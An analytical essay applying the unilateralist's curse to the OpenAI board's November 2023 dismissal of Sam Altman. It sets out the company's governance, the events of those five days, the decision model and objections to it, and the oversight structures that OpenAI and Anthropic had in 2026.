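# Can a board acting within its legal authority still be a unilateral actor? The OpenAI board and the unilateralist's curse

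## What the OpenAI board did in November 2023

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group of well-meaning agents to take harmful actions too often when any one of them can act alone. Each agent estimates the value of the action with some error, and the one who acts is likely to have overestimated it.

On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no warning to staff, investors or business partners. Five days later he was back, and three of the four were losing their seats. As far as the bylaws show, the four had the power to dismiss him. The usual examples of the unilateralist's curse involve people nobody put in charge, such as a scientist who publishes a dangerous result that colleagues had kept to themselves. A board looks different because the law gives it the decision. No published work appears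 to apply the curse to this board at length, so any answer to whether the board was still a unilateral actor in the relevant sense must start from the definition and the facts of the case.

### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. OpenAI attached its certificate of incorporation to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with the Attorney General of California. Under the certificate, the corporation exists for charitable and educational purposes, and no director or other private person may benefit from its income.

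By 2019 OpenAI needed far more money for computing power than it could expect from donors, so it set up a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit negotiated in advance, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

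*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law review article, describes how that control worked. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which governed the for-profit business. Microsoft, the largest investor, held a minority interest and had no vote on the board. The directors had to put the mission, safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits humanity, ahead of investors' profits. They also had the right to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI, so a handful of directors could have cost Microsoft a great deal by deciding that OpenAI had achieved it.

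OpenAI's investors lacked the control that usually comes with funding a company. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, put Microsoft's investment at $13 billion and noted that neither Microsoft nor the big venture capital firms had board seats. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally", meaning that it did not have to confer with investors. This is a weaker claim than the one at issue in the unilateralist's curse, because most boards can take some decisions without asking their investors, and that does not give each of those decisions a built-in bias towards harm.

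### How a majority could remove a director

Under OpenAI's bylaws, which date from January 2016, the directors were also the corporation's only members. This unusual arrangement explains how four people could act so quickly and quietly. Members of a nonprofit without shares have roughly the position of shareholders in an ordinary company. OpenAI's members had the exclusive right to elect directors and to remove them, with or without cause, so no outside body could vote the board out.

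The directors could act without a meeting or prior notice if enough of them signed a written consent to form the majority required at a full meeting. With six directors, four could act this way without warning the other two.

The rules for ordinary board business were stricter. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director by telephone or electronic message, and the board could act in writing only if every director agreed. These rules applied to dismissing a chief executive, because the bylaws gave the board the power to remove officers. On a plain reading, then, the four could not have fired Altman as chief executive in secret while he and his ally Greg Brockman were still directors. But they could have first removed both men as directors, by written consent of the members, and then acted unanimously as the remaining board. It is unclear whether they followed this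 order, since the early public accounts describe video calls but not the paperwork.

The legal position is less clear than most accounts suggest. Under the certificate of incorporation, the corporation has no members, which is hard to reconcile with bylaws that make every director a member. The bylaws also cap the board at seven, yet OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023, so the members had probably amended them by then. Press reports in November 2023 still relied on the 2016 version for the removal rule, and Altman's side fought the decision through negotiation, not in court. It is reasonable to treat the four directors as having had formal authority, meaning the legal power to make a valid decision, though no judge has ruled on the question.

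### Six directors, four votes

Three of the six directors on 17 November ran the company: Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called the six-member board unusually small for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

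The board shrank from nine members to six during 2023, when LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and former Republican congressman Will Hurd left. This reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four, so Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could form a majority on their own.

### The five days

At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. In a separate call shortly afterwards, Sutskever told Brockman he had lost his seat on the board. O'Brien (2023) reported this sequence for the Associated Press in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, based on Brockman's posts that evening. As chair, Brockman would normally have expected to call the board's meetings, but he had not known about the one with Altman.

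In its public announcement, OpenAI (2023) attributed the decision to "a deliberative review process". The board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities. It had lost confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to give up the chair but stay on as president, reporting to her. The announcement gave no example of what Altman had misrepresented or concealed, and the company declined to give O'Brien one.

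Very few people knew of the decision in advance. Fan and Nguyen report that, by Brockman's account, Murati was the only member of the management team who did. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of it about a minute before the public, according to reporting that Confino cites. Brockman resigned from the company the same day, and several senior researchers followed him, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

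Pressure to reverse the decision began within a day. Microsoft and the investment firms Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global tried to bring Altman back. None of them had a vote, but Confino pointed out that investors could hold back future funding and that Microsoft could withhold the computing power OpenAI's systems ran on. On Saturday 18 November, reporters learned that the directors were discussing Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign, then let the deadline for a deal pass.

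On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, was by then trying to rehire both men. The directors refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, who promised an investigation into the firing. Nat Friedman, formerly of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI had reportedly turned the job down, and Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, had declined the directors' request to discuss a merger.

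Microsoft announced on Monday 20 November that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research laboratory there. On the same day, OpenAI's employees published an open letter to the board. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors reinstated the two men and then resigned. They also asked for two new independent directors and told the board that its conduct showed it lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI". Published counts rose as more people signed, from nearly 670 out of 700 employees (Fan and Nguyen) to more than 700 out of about 750 (Confino) and finally about 745 out of 770, or 97 per cent.

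Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter calling for the board to resign. Sutskever, who had told Altman three days earlier that he was fired, also publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions. His reversal left three directors defending the decision to fire Altman, which had needed four votes.

A letter signed by 97 per cent of the staff is strong evidence that the company could not go on under that board, but weaker evidence that the directors had misjudged Altman. The employees had not seen the board's reasons, and many of them had money at stake. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), a law firm's commentary on the affair, notes that the firing derailed a planned share sale, led by Thrive, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let employees sell shares they could not otherwise trade. Toner later said that many employees had also feared retaliation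 if they did not support Altman. Many signatories may still have sincerely thought the decision was bad for the mission as well as for their savings.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Brockman came back as president. The new initial board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who had removed Altman to stay on. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats under the deal, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. The planned share sale went ahead. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an outside law firm had finished its review.

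The structure outlasted the board. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its ownership, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took an equity stake then worth about $130 billion. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the nonprofit remained in control of the business.

### The dispute over motive

The directors' official reason for firing Altman was that they had lost trust in him. Many outsiders assumed that the real reason was safety, and that the board thought Altman was pushing powerful technology to market too fast. Some reporting gave this assumption some support. According to Confino, the New York Times reported that Sutskever had this worry. One source cited by Fan and Nguyen described a split in which Altman and Brockman favoured commercial growth, while Sutskever and his allies favoured the nonprofit mission. Other reports, published on the day Altman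 returned, linked the firing to a research advance known inside the company as Q*.

The board's history made it easy to believe that the directors removed Altman over safety. In November 2015, in an email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The bylaws that OpenAI adopted six weeks later have no such clause, but the idea of the board as a last safeguard survived, and people assumed that the directors were acting on it when they removed Altman.

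Toner and Shear both rejected this account. Toner denied that the directors had wanted to slow the company's work and said the issue was whether the board could supervise it. Shear, who had no part in the firing, said after speaking to the board that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In May 2024 Toner gave examples of why the board had lost trust in Altman. She said that he had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

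The last of her examples shows that the two explanations are compatible. A board responsible for a technology's safety depends on what the chief executive tells it about safety. If the directors believed that he was misleading them about it, they could have dismissed him for lack of candour and still have been thinking about the risks to everyone else, even if they had no wish to delay any product.

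Sworn testimony from 2025 and the trial of *Musk v. Altman* in April and May 2026 have since added to the record. Musk had sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Altman told the court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Because the witnesses testified under oath, their accounts are better evidence than anonymous briefing, but they reached the public through a lawsuit in which one side was looking for evidence that would damage Altman. The case ended without a decision on the merits because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. According to DW, the judge accepted the verdict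 and dismissed his claims.

Motive matters here because the curse concerns agents who are trying to do good. Whether they acted over trust or safety, the directors were doing what they believed their duty to the mission required, so the theory can at least apply to them. If they had been settling scores or protecting their own investments, their aims would explain the trouble without a theory of honest errors of judgment. Sutskever's motives are the hardest of the four to judge. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role at the company in October 2023, which gave him a personal grievance alongside whatever he believed about the mission, and Sutskever abandoned the decision within three days. The three outside directors had no equity in OpenAI to protect.

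## The unilateralist's curse: what it says and when it applies

If the four directors who dismissed Altman were trying to serve OpenAI's mission, any mistake they made was an honest one. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, explains how such mistakes can add up to a bias in a whole group. The journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), keeps the same model and drops some of the replies to critics.

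"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of scientists who are working on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help someone build a biological weapon, or help others defend against one. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Nobody in the group is malicious or unusually foolish. But the discovery stays secret only if every member keeps quiet, so the member who views publication most favourably decides for everyone.

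"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also gives historical cases. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting, which many other people could have done before him. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues consider the release of the rabbits a clear mistake, but think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong to publish.

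### How honest errors add up

Suppose that N agents are each considering the same initiative. Its true value, V*, is positive if the initiative would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Nobody knows V*, so each agent forms an estimate, equal to V* plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x.

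Now take a harmful initiative, so that V* is negative. An agent will correctly leave it alone if the error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error no greater than −V*. This has probability F(−V*), so the chance that any one agent wrongly acts is:

p = 1 − F(−V*)

The harm is avoided only if all N agents refrain. Since their errors are independent, the probability of this is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one agent wrongly acts is:

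P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues work this out for errors that follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an initiative with a true value of −1. The harm is then as large as a typical error of judgment. F(1) is about 0.84, which gives these results:

| Agents able to act | Chance that all refrain | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
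| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% |
| 20 | 3% | 97% |

The last row fits another of their examples, in which any of twenty technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. As the number of agents grows, the chance that at least one wrongly acts rises towards certainty. The 2013 version includes a proof of this, except when errors have an upper limit and the initiative's net harm exceeds that limit, because then nobody will misjudge it badly enough to act.

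Individual agents judge no worse in the bottom row than in the top one. Each still has a 16 per cent chance of getting it wrong, and is as likely to underestimate the initiative as to overestimate it. The bias arises because the highest estimate determines whether the initiative goes ahead. Although the average of five estimates tends to be close to the true value, the highest of the five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above it.

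Excessive caution does much less damage in this model. If the initiative would do good, with a value of +1, it goes undone only when all five agents underestimate it badly enough to refrain, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. One agent's timidity usually makes no difference because another agent will act, but a harmful initiative goes ahead if even one agent is overconfident enough to act.

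The curse is therefore a claim about how often a group will go wrong, and it can't show that a particular person who acted alone was mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues expect a milder form of the problem to remain even when someone can undo the initiative, because undoing it uses up resources, the damage may come before anyone notices, and people who disagree may waste effort reversing each other's actions. The theory could therefore still apply to Altman's dismissal, even though he returned after five days.

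### Auctions and vetoes

The name comes from the winner's curse in auction theory. Several bidders each estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much, and the overpayment tends to grow with the number of bidders. The unilateralist's curse has the same structure, except that the unilateralist is trying to do good for everyone rather than make a good purchase for himself.

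The same arithmetic applies when any one member of a group can block an initiative. Suppose that five people can each veto a project with a true value of +1, and each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. There is then a 58 per cent chance that at least one will stop it. Bostrom and colleagues count this spoiler case as part of the curse, and illustrate it with the Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses.

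Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. They accept that national interest explains some of these vetoes, so the Council fits the model only in part. A person who can veto something on a group's behalf is as exposed to error as one who can act on its behalf. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applied the spoiler case to online discussion, where people sometimes cite the curse as a reason to keep quiet.

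Both cases are extremes of a single scale. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes committees of n members that accept a proposal if at least k of them approve. Majority rule lies between the original curse, where k is 1 and any member can push the proposal through, and the spoiler case, where k equals n and any member can stop it.

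### A checklist of conditions

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative whatever the other members do. Their result also depends on some assumptions about the agents and the initiative. Together these give six conditions to check in any real case:

1. Several agents are able to act. A single decision-maker can also be wrong, 16 per cent of the time in the example above, but there are no other agents to multiply the risk.
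2. One agent is enough. If an initiative needs the support of two or more people, the most optimistic person can no longer settle the matter alone. In the spoiler case, one agent must be enough to block it.
3. The agents' errors are at least partly independent. If all of them make exactly the same mistake, five agents will go wrong no more often than one. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) gives the figures for two beliefs that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time: the chance that at least one is wrong is 36 per cent if the errors are independent and 20 per cent if they are fully shared.
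4. The agents have a common aim. They disagree about whether the initiative would serve the common good, and none of them is pursuing a private interest.
5. The value of the initiative does not depend on who undertakes it. A weapon design is equally dangerous whoever publishes it, whereas a peace offer may be worthless unless it comes from a head of state.
6. The agents do not correct for being the most optimistic. Each takes their own estimate at face value.

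Some of these conditions can hold only partly. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in the 2013 version that real agents often share some information, start from different assumptions and are unsure how many others could act. This makes the calculation much more complicated, and the size of the bias varies from case to case. The bias disappears only if one of the conditions fails completely, for example when only one person is able to act.

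### Correcting for being the most optimistic

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Principle of Conformity" proposes the principle of conformity as an answer to the curse. Under this principle, agents in a unilateralist situation who are acting for the common good should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the bias. The paper describes three ways to do this. Agents can share their information and reasoning before anyone decides. Each agent can adjust their own estimate. Or agents can keep their opinions but defer in their actions, for example to the law, to a majority vote or to one person whom the group has chosen to decide.

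Agents can adjust their own estimates without communicating, and economists had already worked out how to do this for auctions. A sensible bidder estimates what the item is worth assuming that his bid wins, which means everyone else thought it was worth less. He then bids below his original estimate, which is called bid shading. An agent in a unilateralist situation can likewise estimate what the initiative is worth assuming that nobody else would undertake it.

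It may seem odd to assume this without knowing what the others think. But the agent's choice matters only if nobody else would act. If someone else is going to publish the secret anyway, keeping quiet will not protect it. The agent should therefore concentrate on the case in which their own decision settles the outcome, which the authors call "winning", and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

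P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win)

An agent is more likely to be the only one in favour of an initiative when the initiative is bad than when it is good. Being the only supporter is therefore evidence against the initiative and lowers its expected value.

To turn this into a rule, suppose that every agent acts only if their estimate is above some threshold T. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of initiatives follow a standard normal distribution, so that good and bad ones are equally common, and that the errors do too. The best threshold for N agents is the value of T that maximises:

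∫ V × P(V) × [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

Here P(V) is how common initiatives of value V are, and the term in square brackets is the chance that at least one agent's estimate of V is above the threshold. The whole expression is the average benefit to the group. The best threshold is zero for one agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

The two-agent case shows where these numbers come from. If no one else could act, an agent with an estimate of 0.54 should expect a true value of about 0.27, because an estimate this noisy should get only half weight. The agent then supposes that the other agent, following the same rule, has decided not to act. The other estimate must then be below 0.54, which lowers the expected value from 0.27 to zero. At any lower estimate, the agent should expect the initiative to do harm.

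Thresholds this high make mistaken action much less likely. For an initiative with a true value of −1, the chance that someone wrongly acts drops from 29 to 12 per cent with two agents, and from 50 to 9 per cent with four. But the group will also miss some good opportunities. With four agents and a true value of +1, the chance that someone acts falls from almost 100 to 94 per cent.

In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) showed that rules of this kind are stable. When identical agents who cannot communicate all follow the best shared rule, none can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. He added that a group might do even better by giving its members different roles.

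In practice, nobody can calculate a precise threshold for acting, because they would need to know how many others could act, how reliable their judgments are and whether they are following the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues think this method will usually be impractical, because people have limited powers of calculation and the value of a real initiative is seldom a single number. It is easier to apply the general principle that the more people who could have acted and chose not to, the stronger the case someone needs before going ahead.

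### Do rational agents already correct for it?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that sensible people may already correct for the curse by reasoning alone. It uses a simpler model, in which several researchers must each decide whether to write a risky paper. Each has a private impression of whether the paper would do good or harm, and these impressions are right more often than not. If all the researchers simply followed their impressions, one with a favourable impression would realise that their choice mattered only if everyone else had an unfavourable one. With three or more researchers, the balance of evidence would then be against writing the paper, so a rational researcher would not write it.

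But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent, their silence is no longer evidence of their impressions, and each researcher has reason to trust their own impression again. Researchers with a favourable impression can avoid this problem by writing the paper only some of the time. With 15 researchers whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, each one who thinks the paper would do good should write it with a probability of about 15 per cent.

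This limits the original result, which is why the checklist includes its last condition, but it doesn't remove the danger. With these figures, researchers who naively followed their impressions would release a harmful paper almost 99 per cent of the time. Rational researchers would still release it about 43 per cent of the time, and would fail to release a beneficial paper about 18 per cent of the time. The essay concludes that rational agents who act separately remain "rather lousy" at the task and would do far better to take a majority vote.

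The reasoning comes from research on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models a rule under which all jurors must agree to convict, so any one of them can block a conviction. In this model, jurors who consider when their vote would change the verdict can convict the innocent and acquit the guilty more often than they would under a simple majority, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people. People often assume instead that requiring unanimity protects innocent defendants.

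Experiments suggest that many people do not reason like this. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) describes one in which the experimenters draw a ball from a jar of seven red balls and three blue ones. A participant and two computers then vote on its colour, and the participant wins a prize if the majority is right. One computer always votes red, and the other always votes for the true colour. The participant's vote can change the result only if the computers disagree, which happens only if the ball is blue, so the participant should always vote blue. Only about 15 per cent did. When the experimenters explained that the vote would count only if the computers disagreed, 54 per cent got it right.

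*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reported an earlier version of the experiment, in which between 50 and 80 per cent of participants failed to choose the best option, depending on how much feedback they received. *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (Esponda and Vespa, 2023) later linked this difficulty to the winner's curse, finding that people bid too much in auctions largely because they don't focus on the situations in which their bid makes a difference.

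Some evidence suggests that people do make this correction. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six people and found that many participants who needed a unanimous verdict voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The LessWrong essay also cites a study of federal auctions in which firms bid quite rationally. Such firms have money at stake and may have bid many times before. People facing a rare decision, with no clear odds and little feedback on earlier ones, have less chance to learn, so it would be unwise to assume that they have already made the correction.

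### Institutions and mavericks

Armstrong returned to the subject in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), after the journal version appeared. He writes that the argument "has the advantage of being true", but that societies already have ways of coping with many of the situations it describes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs can also reasonably pursue ideas that most people think worthless, since society benefits from the few that succeed.

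Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where these protections are missing. He names three such areas: small risks of extreme disaster, activities that governments regulate poorly, and new technologies. He gives future artificial intelligence as an example that fits all three. His objection therefore narrows the theory's scope but doesn't exclude a company like OpenAI.

A more awkward problem for Bostrom and colleagues is that history seems full of people who were right to defy everyone else. They admitted in 2013 that, under their principle, Galileo apparently should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, and called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". The 2016 version leaves out Galileo but still concedes the general point, using Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as its example. *Conformity in Scientific Networks*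 (2023) supports the worry with a model in which a tendency to conform can leave scientists with worse beliefs.

Hornbein (2020) took the objection further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He listed people whose independent actions did great good, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argued that a general principle of conformity would slow progress almost everywhere. But the curse applies only to groups with a common aim, and Schindler and Tubman were resisting people whose aims were quite different from theirs. Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, is a better example for Hornbein because the doctors who rejected his advice presumably also wanted their patients to live.

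Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. Mavericks may also have been lucky. The 2013 version compares centuries of support for scientific innovation to one large bet that happened to succeed. Finally, other pressures, such as excessive respect for authority, may have made people so reluctant to act alone that the curse brought the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level.

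The first of these replies is hard to test, but in the model, good results from unilateral action are compatible with the curse. Under the assumptions behind the threshold calculation, a single agent who acts on any positive estimate will do harm in 25 per cent of their initiatives. With five such agents, each able to act alone, the share of harmful initiatives rises to 40 per cent. Most initiatives are beneficial in both cases, so one would expect a long list of successful mavericks in either. The group of five still gains on average, but its gain per initiative considered is 0.21, compared with 0.28 if only one of them could decide.

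Hornbein points out that loyalty, fear of punishment and the habit of going along with others still discourage people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that if these pressures are strong enough in a particular group, telling its members to conform even more could make its decisions worse. In 2013 they also considered the risk that their principle would help groups that are already powerful to work together. They gave the example of a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss could break up by leaving. Society is better off if each boss remains willing to leave without consulting the others.

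## Whether an authorised board is one decision-maker or one of many

The unilateralist's curse requires several agents who can each act, and only the board seems to have been able to dismiss Altman. OpenAI's bylaws gave the board the power to dismiss officers. Microsoft, the investors, the employees and individual directors had no such power. If nobody else could have made the decision, there was only one agent and the theory predicts no bias, however abruptly the four directors acted.

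### Giving the decision to one agent

Bostrom and colleagues support this line of thought with an arbitrary rule. Among the people able to undertake an initiative, the tallest should go ahead if they think it would do more good than harm, and the others should do nothing. Height is no guide to judgment, but the rule removes the group's bias because the decision no longer falls to whoever has the highest estimate of the initiative's value. With five agents, the rule does nearly as well as the adjusted thresholds a careful group would use, and nobody has to calculate anything or find out what the others think.

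In the model, letting the tallest of five agents decide raises the average gain per initiative from 0.21 to 0.28. An agent who knew the true value of every initiative would average 0.40, so choosing the decider by height recovers more than a third of what the five lose through error.

A board has a better claim to decide than someone chosen for an arbitrary trait such as height. Bostrom and colleagues also propose a more practical norm, under which agents defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so. They point out that laws often require a democratic decision, or give one person or body special authority over a particular field. Informal agreements can help too. In the early 2000s, after two studies were published that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen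 papers for possible misuse and to take outside advice on them.

On this view, the four directors followed the norm by using the institution that existed for the purpose, and everyone else should have deferred.

Some acts are easier than others to restrict to one decision-maker. A rule that the head of a laboratory decides about publication does not stop the other scientists from talking, so it protects a secret only while they all obey it. But only someone with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can do so. If Nadella had announced on 16 November that Altman was fired, Altman would have gone to work the next day as chief executive. Nobody except the board could have dismissed him, even by ignoring its authority, and this is the best reason for thinking that N, the number of agents able to act, was 1.

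### The errors of a single decider

Letting one agent decide removes only the group's bias. Bostrom and colleagues say that letting the tallest person decide gives no protection against errors or biases in that person's own judgment.

A biased decider can do much worse than an unbiased one. Suppose the decider overrates every initiative by one standard deviation, the size of a typical error in the model. The chance of wrongly undertaking an initiative with a true value of −1 then rises from 16 to 50 per cent, the same as for four unbiased agents who can each act alone. If the four directors had judged Altman too harshly, perhaps because their evidence was one-sided, the fact that only they could dismiss him would not have made a wrongful dismissal less likely.

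### One board for each company

The norm about institutions applies only if universal deference would lift the curse. Bostrom and colleagues give a case where it would not. Many activities with international effects have no relevant international law, so people who defer to their national laws create a new unilateralist situation between nations. The nation with the most favourable view of the initiative is the most likely to allow it. In the example of twenty nations that could each cool the planet, every government could be acting lawfully within its own borders.

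AI companies are in a similar position. Each board may lawfully approve the release of its own company's models but cannot forbid a release by another company, so the sole decision-maker within a company is one of several across the industry. Suppose a new capability would do more harm than good in public hands. Even if every employee at every company deferred to their board, the capability would become public if a single board overestimated its benefits and released it.

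It matters, then, whether two boards face the same initiative or separate ones. A reasonable test is whether one board's action settles the outcome for the other. Once one company has released a dangerous capability, a rival can no longer keep that capability from the public by holding back its own version. By contrast, every company's board can dismiss its chief executive, but no other company's board could have settled whether Altman kept his job.

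Moving the decision up a level makes a mistaken release less likely. Suppose five countries have four AI companies each, all considering the same release with a true value of −1. If every company decides for itself, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 97 per cent. If a single authority in each country decides for its companies, the chance falls to 58 per cent. With one authority for the whole world, it is 16 per cent.

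Real governments are more likely to have the power to refuse a release than to order one. A harmful release then needs two mistakes in the same country, one by a company and one by its government. If all these errors are independent, the chance that a harmful release happens somewhere falls to about 34 per cent. But each government will also refuse a beneficial release, with a value of +1, about 16 per cent of the time.

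Something like this second check appeared in June 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. The administration approved access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. That put an authority above the board for one release by one American company, but it did not apply to companies in other countries.

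Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported Altman's call for global standards in September and his statement that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable. If a global standard were binding, the contest could not move to a higher level. But the permanent members' vetoes make the Security Council a poor place to adopt one quickly.

### Acting alone without being cursed

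In everyday speech, people act unilaterally when they act without the agreement of others whom the decision affects. The dismissal of Altman was plainly unilateral in this sense, since the directors asked neither the staff nor the investors. The curse, however, depends on how many other agents could have done the same thing.

A judge can sentence a defendant without the defendant's agreement, so the decision is unilateral in the everyday sense. The curse does not apply, because no other judge can pass that sentence. Conversely, a company's board might consult its staff, investors and customers, win their support, and release a model whose capabilities every rival board had judged too dangerous. Nobody at the company would feel that the board had acted alone, but its decision would be a clear case of the curse.

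Legal authority is a further matter again. An agent may have it or lack it, and either way the curse may or may not apply:

| | Subject to the curse | Not subject to the curse |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | Several companies' boards each decide whether to release the same dangerous capability | OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive |
| **Not authorised** | One scientist reveals a discovery that the rest of the group wants to keep secret | A technician with the only password shuts down a system against orders |

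Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation by what each agent can do, and their definition does not mention permission, so a lawful decision can still be subject to the curse. This may be easy to miss because discussions of the curse usually draw their examples from the bottom left. The technician's case shows that lacking authority is not enough to bring the curse about. Shutting down the system may be reckless, and the employer may be right to object, but no one else had the password, so the decision was not left to the most optimistic member of a group.

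The table sorts decisions by their exposure to a bias, and a decision in any of the four cells can turn out well.

### Who holds these powers in 2026

OpenAI has changed its structure since it dismissed Altman, and Anthropic, its closest rival, also has an unusual structure. At both companies, decisions about a release or the chief executive now involve more than one body.

Under the restructuring of 28 October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who had opposed the original plan, sets out what the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation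 can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds its power over releases. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained these terms in exchange for not opposing the restructuring, and can in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties.

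This formally gives OpenAI a second body that can check the first, but Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The committee's chair must be someone who does not sit on the company's board. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) found that nearly all of the directors still held both positions in June 2026. Gioino also reported that Fried, of Harvard Law School, considered them no more constrained than the board had been in 2023.

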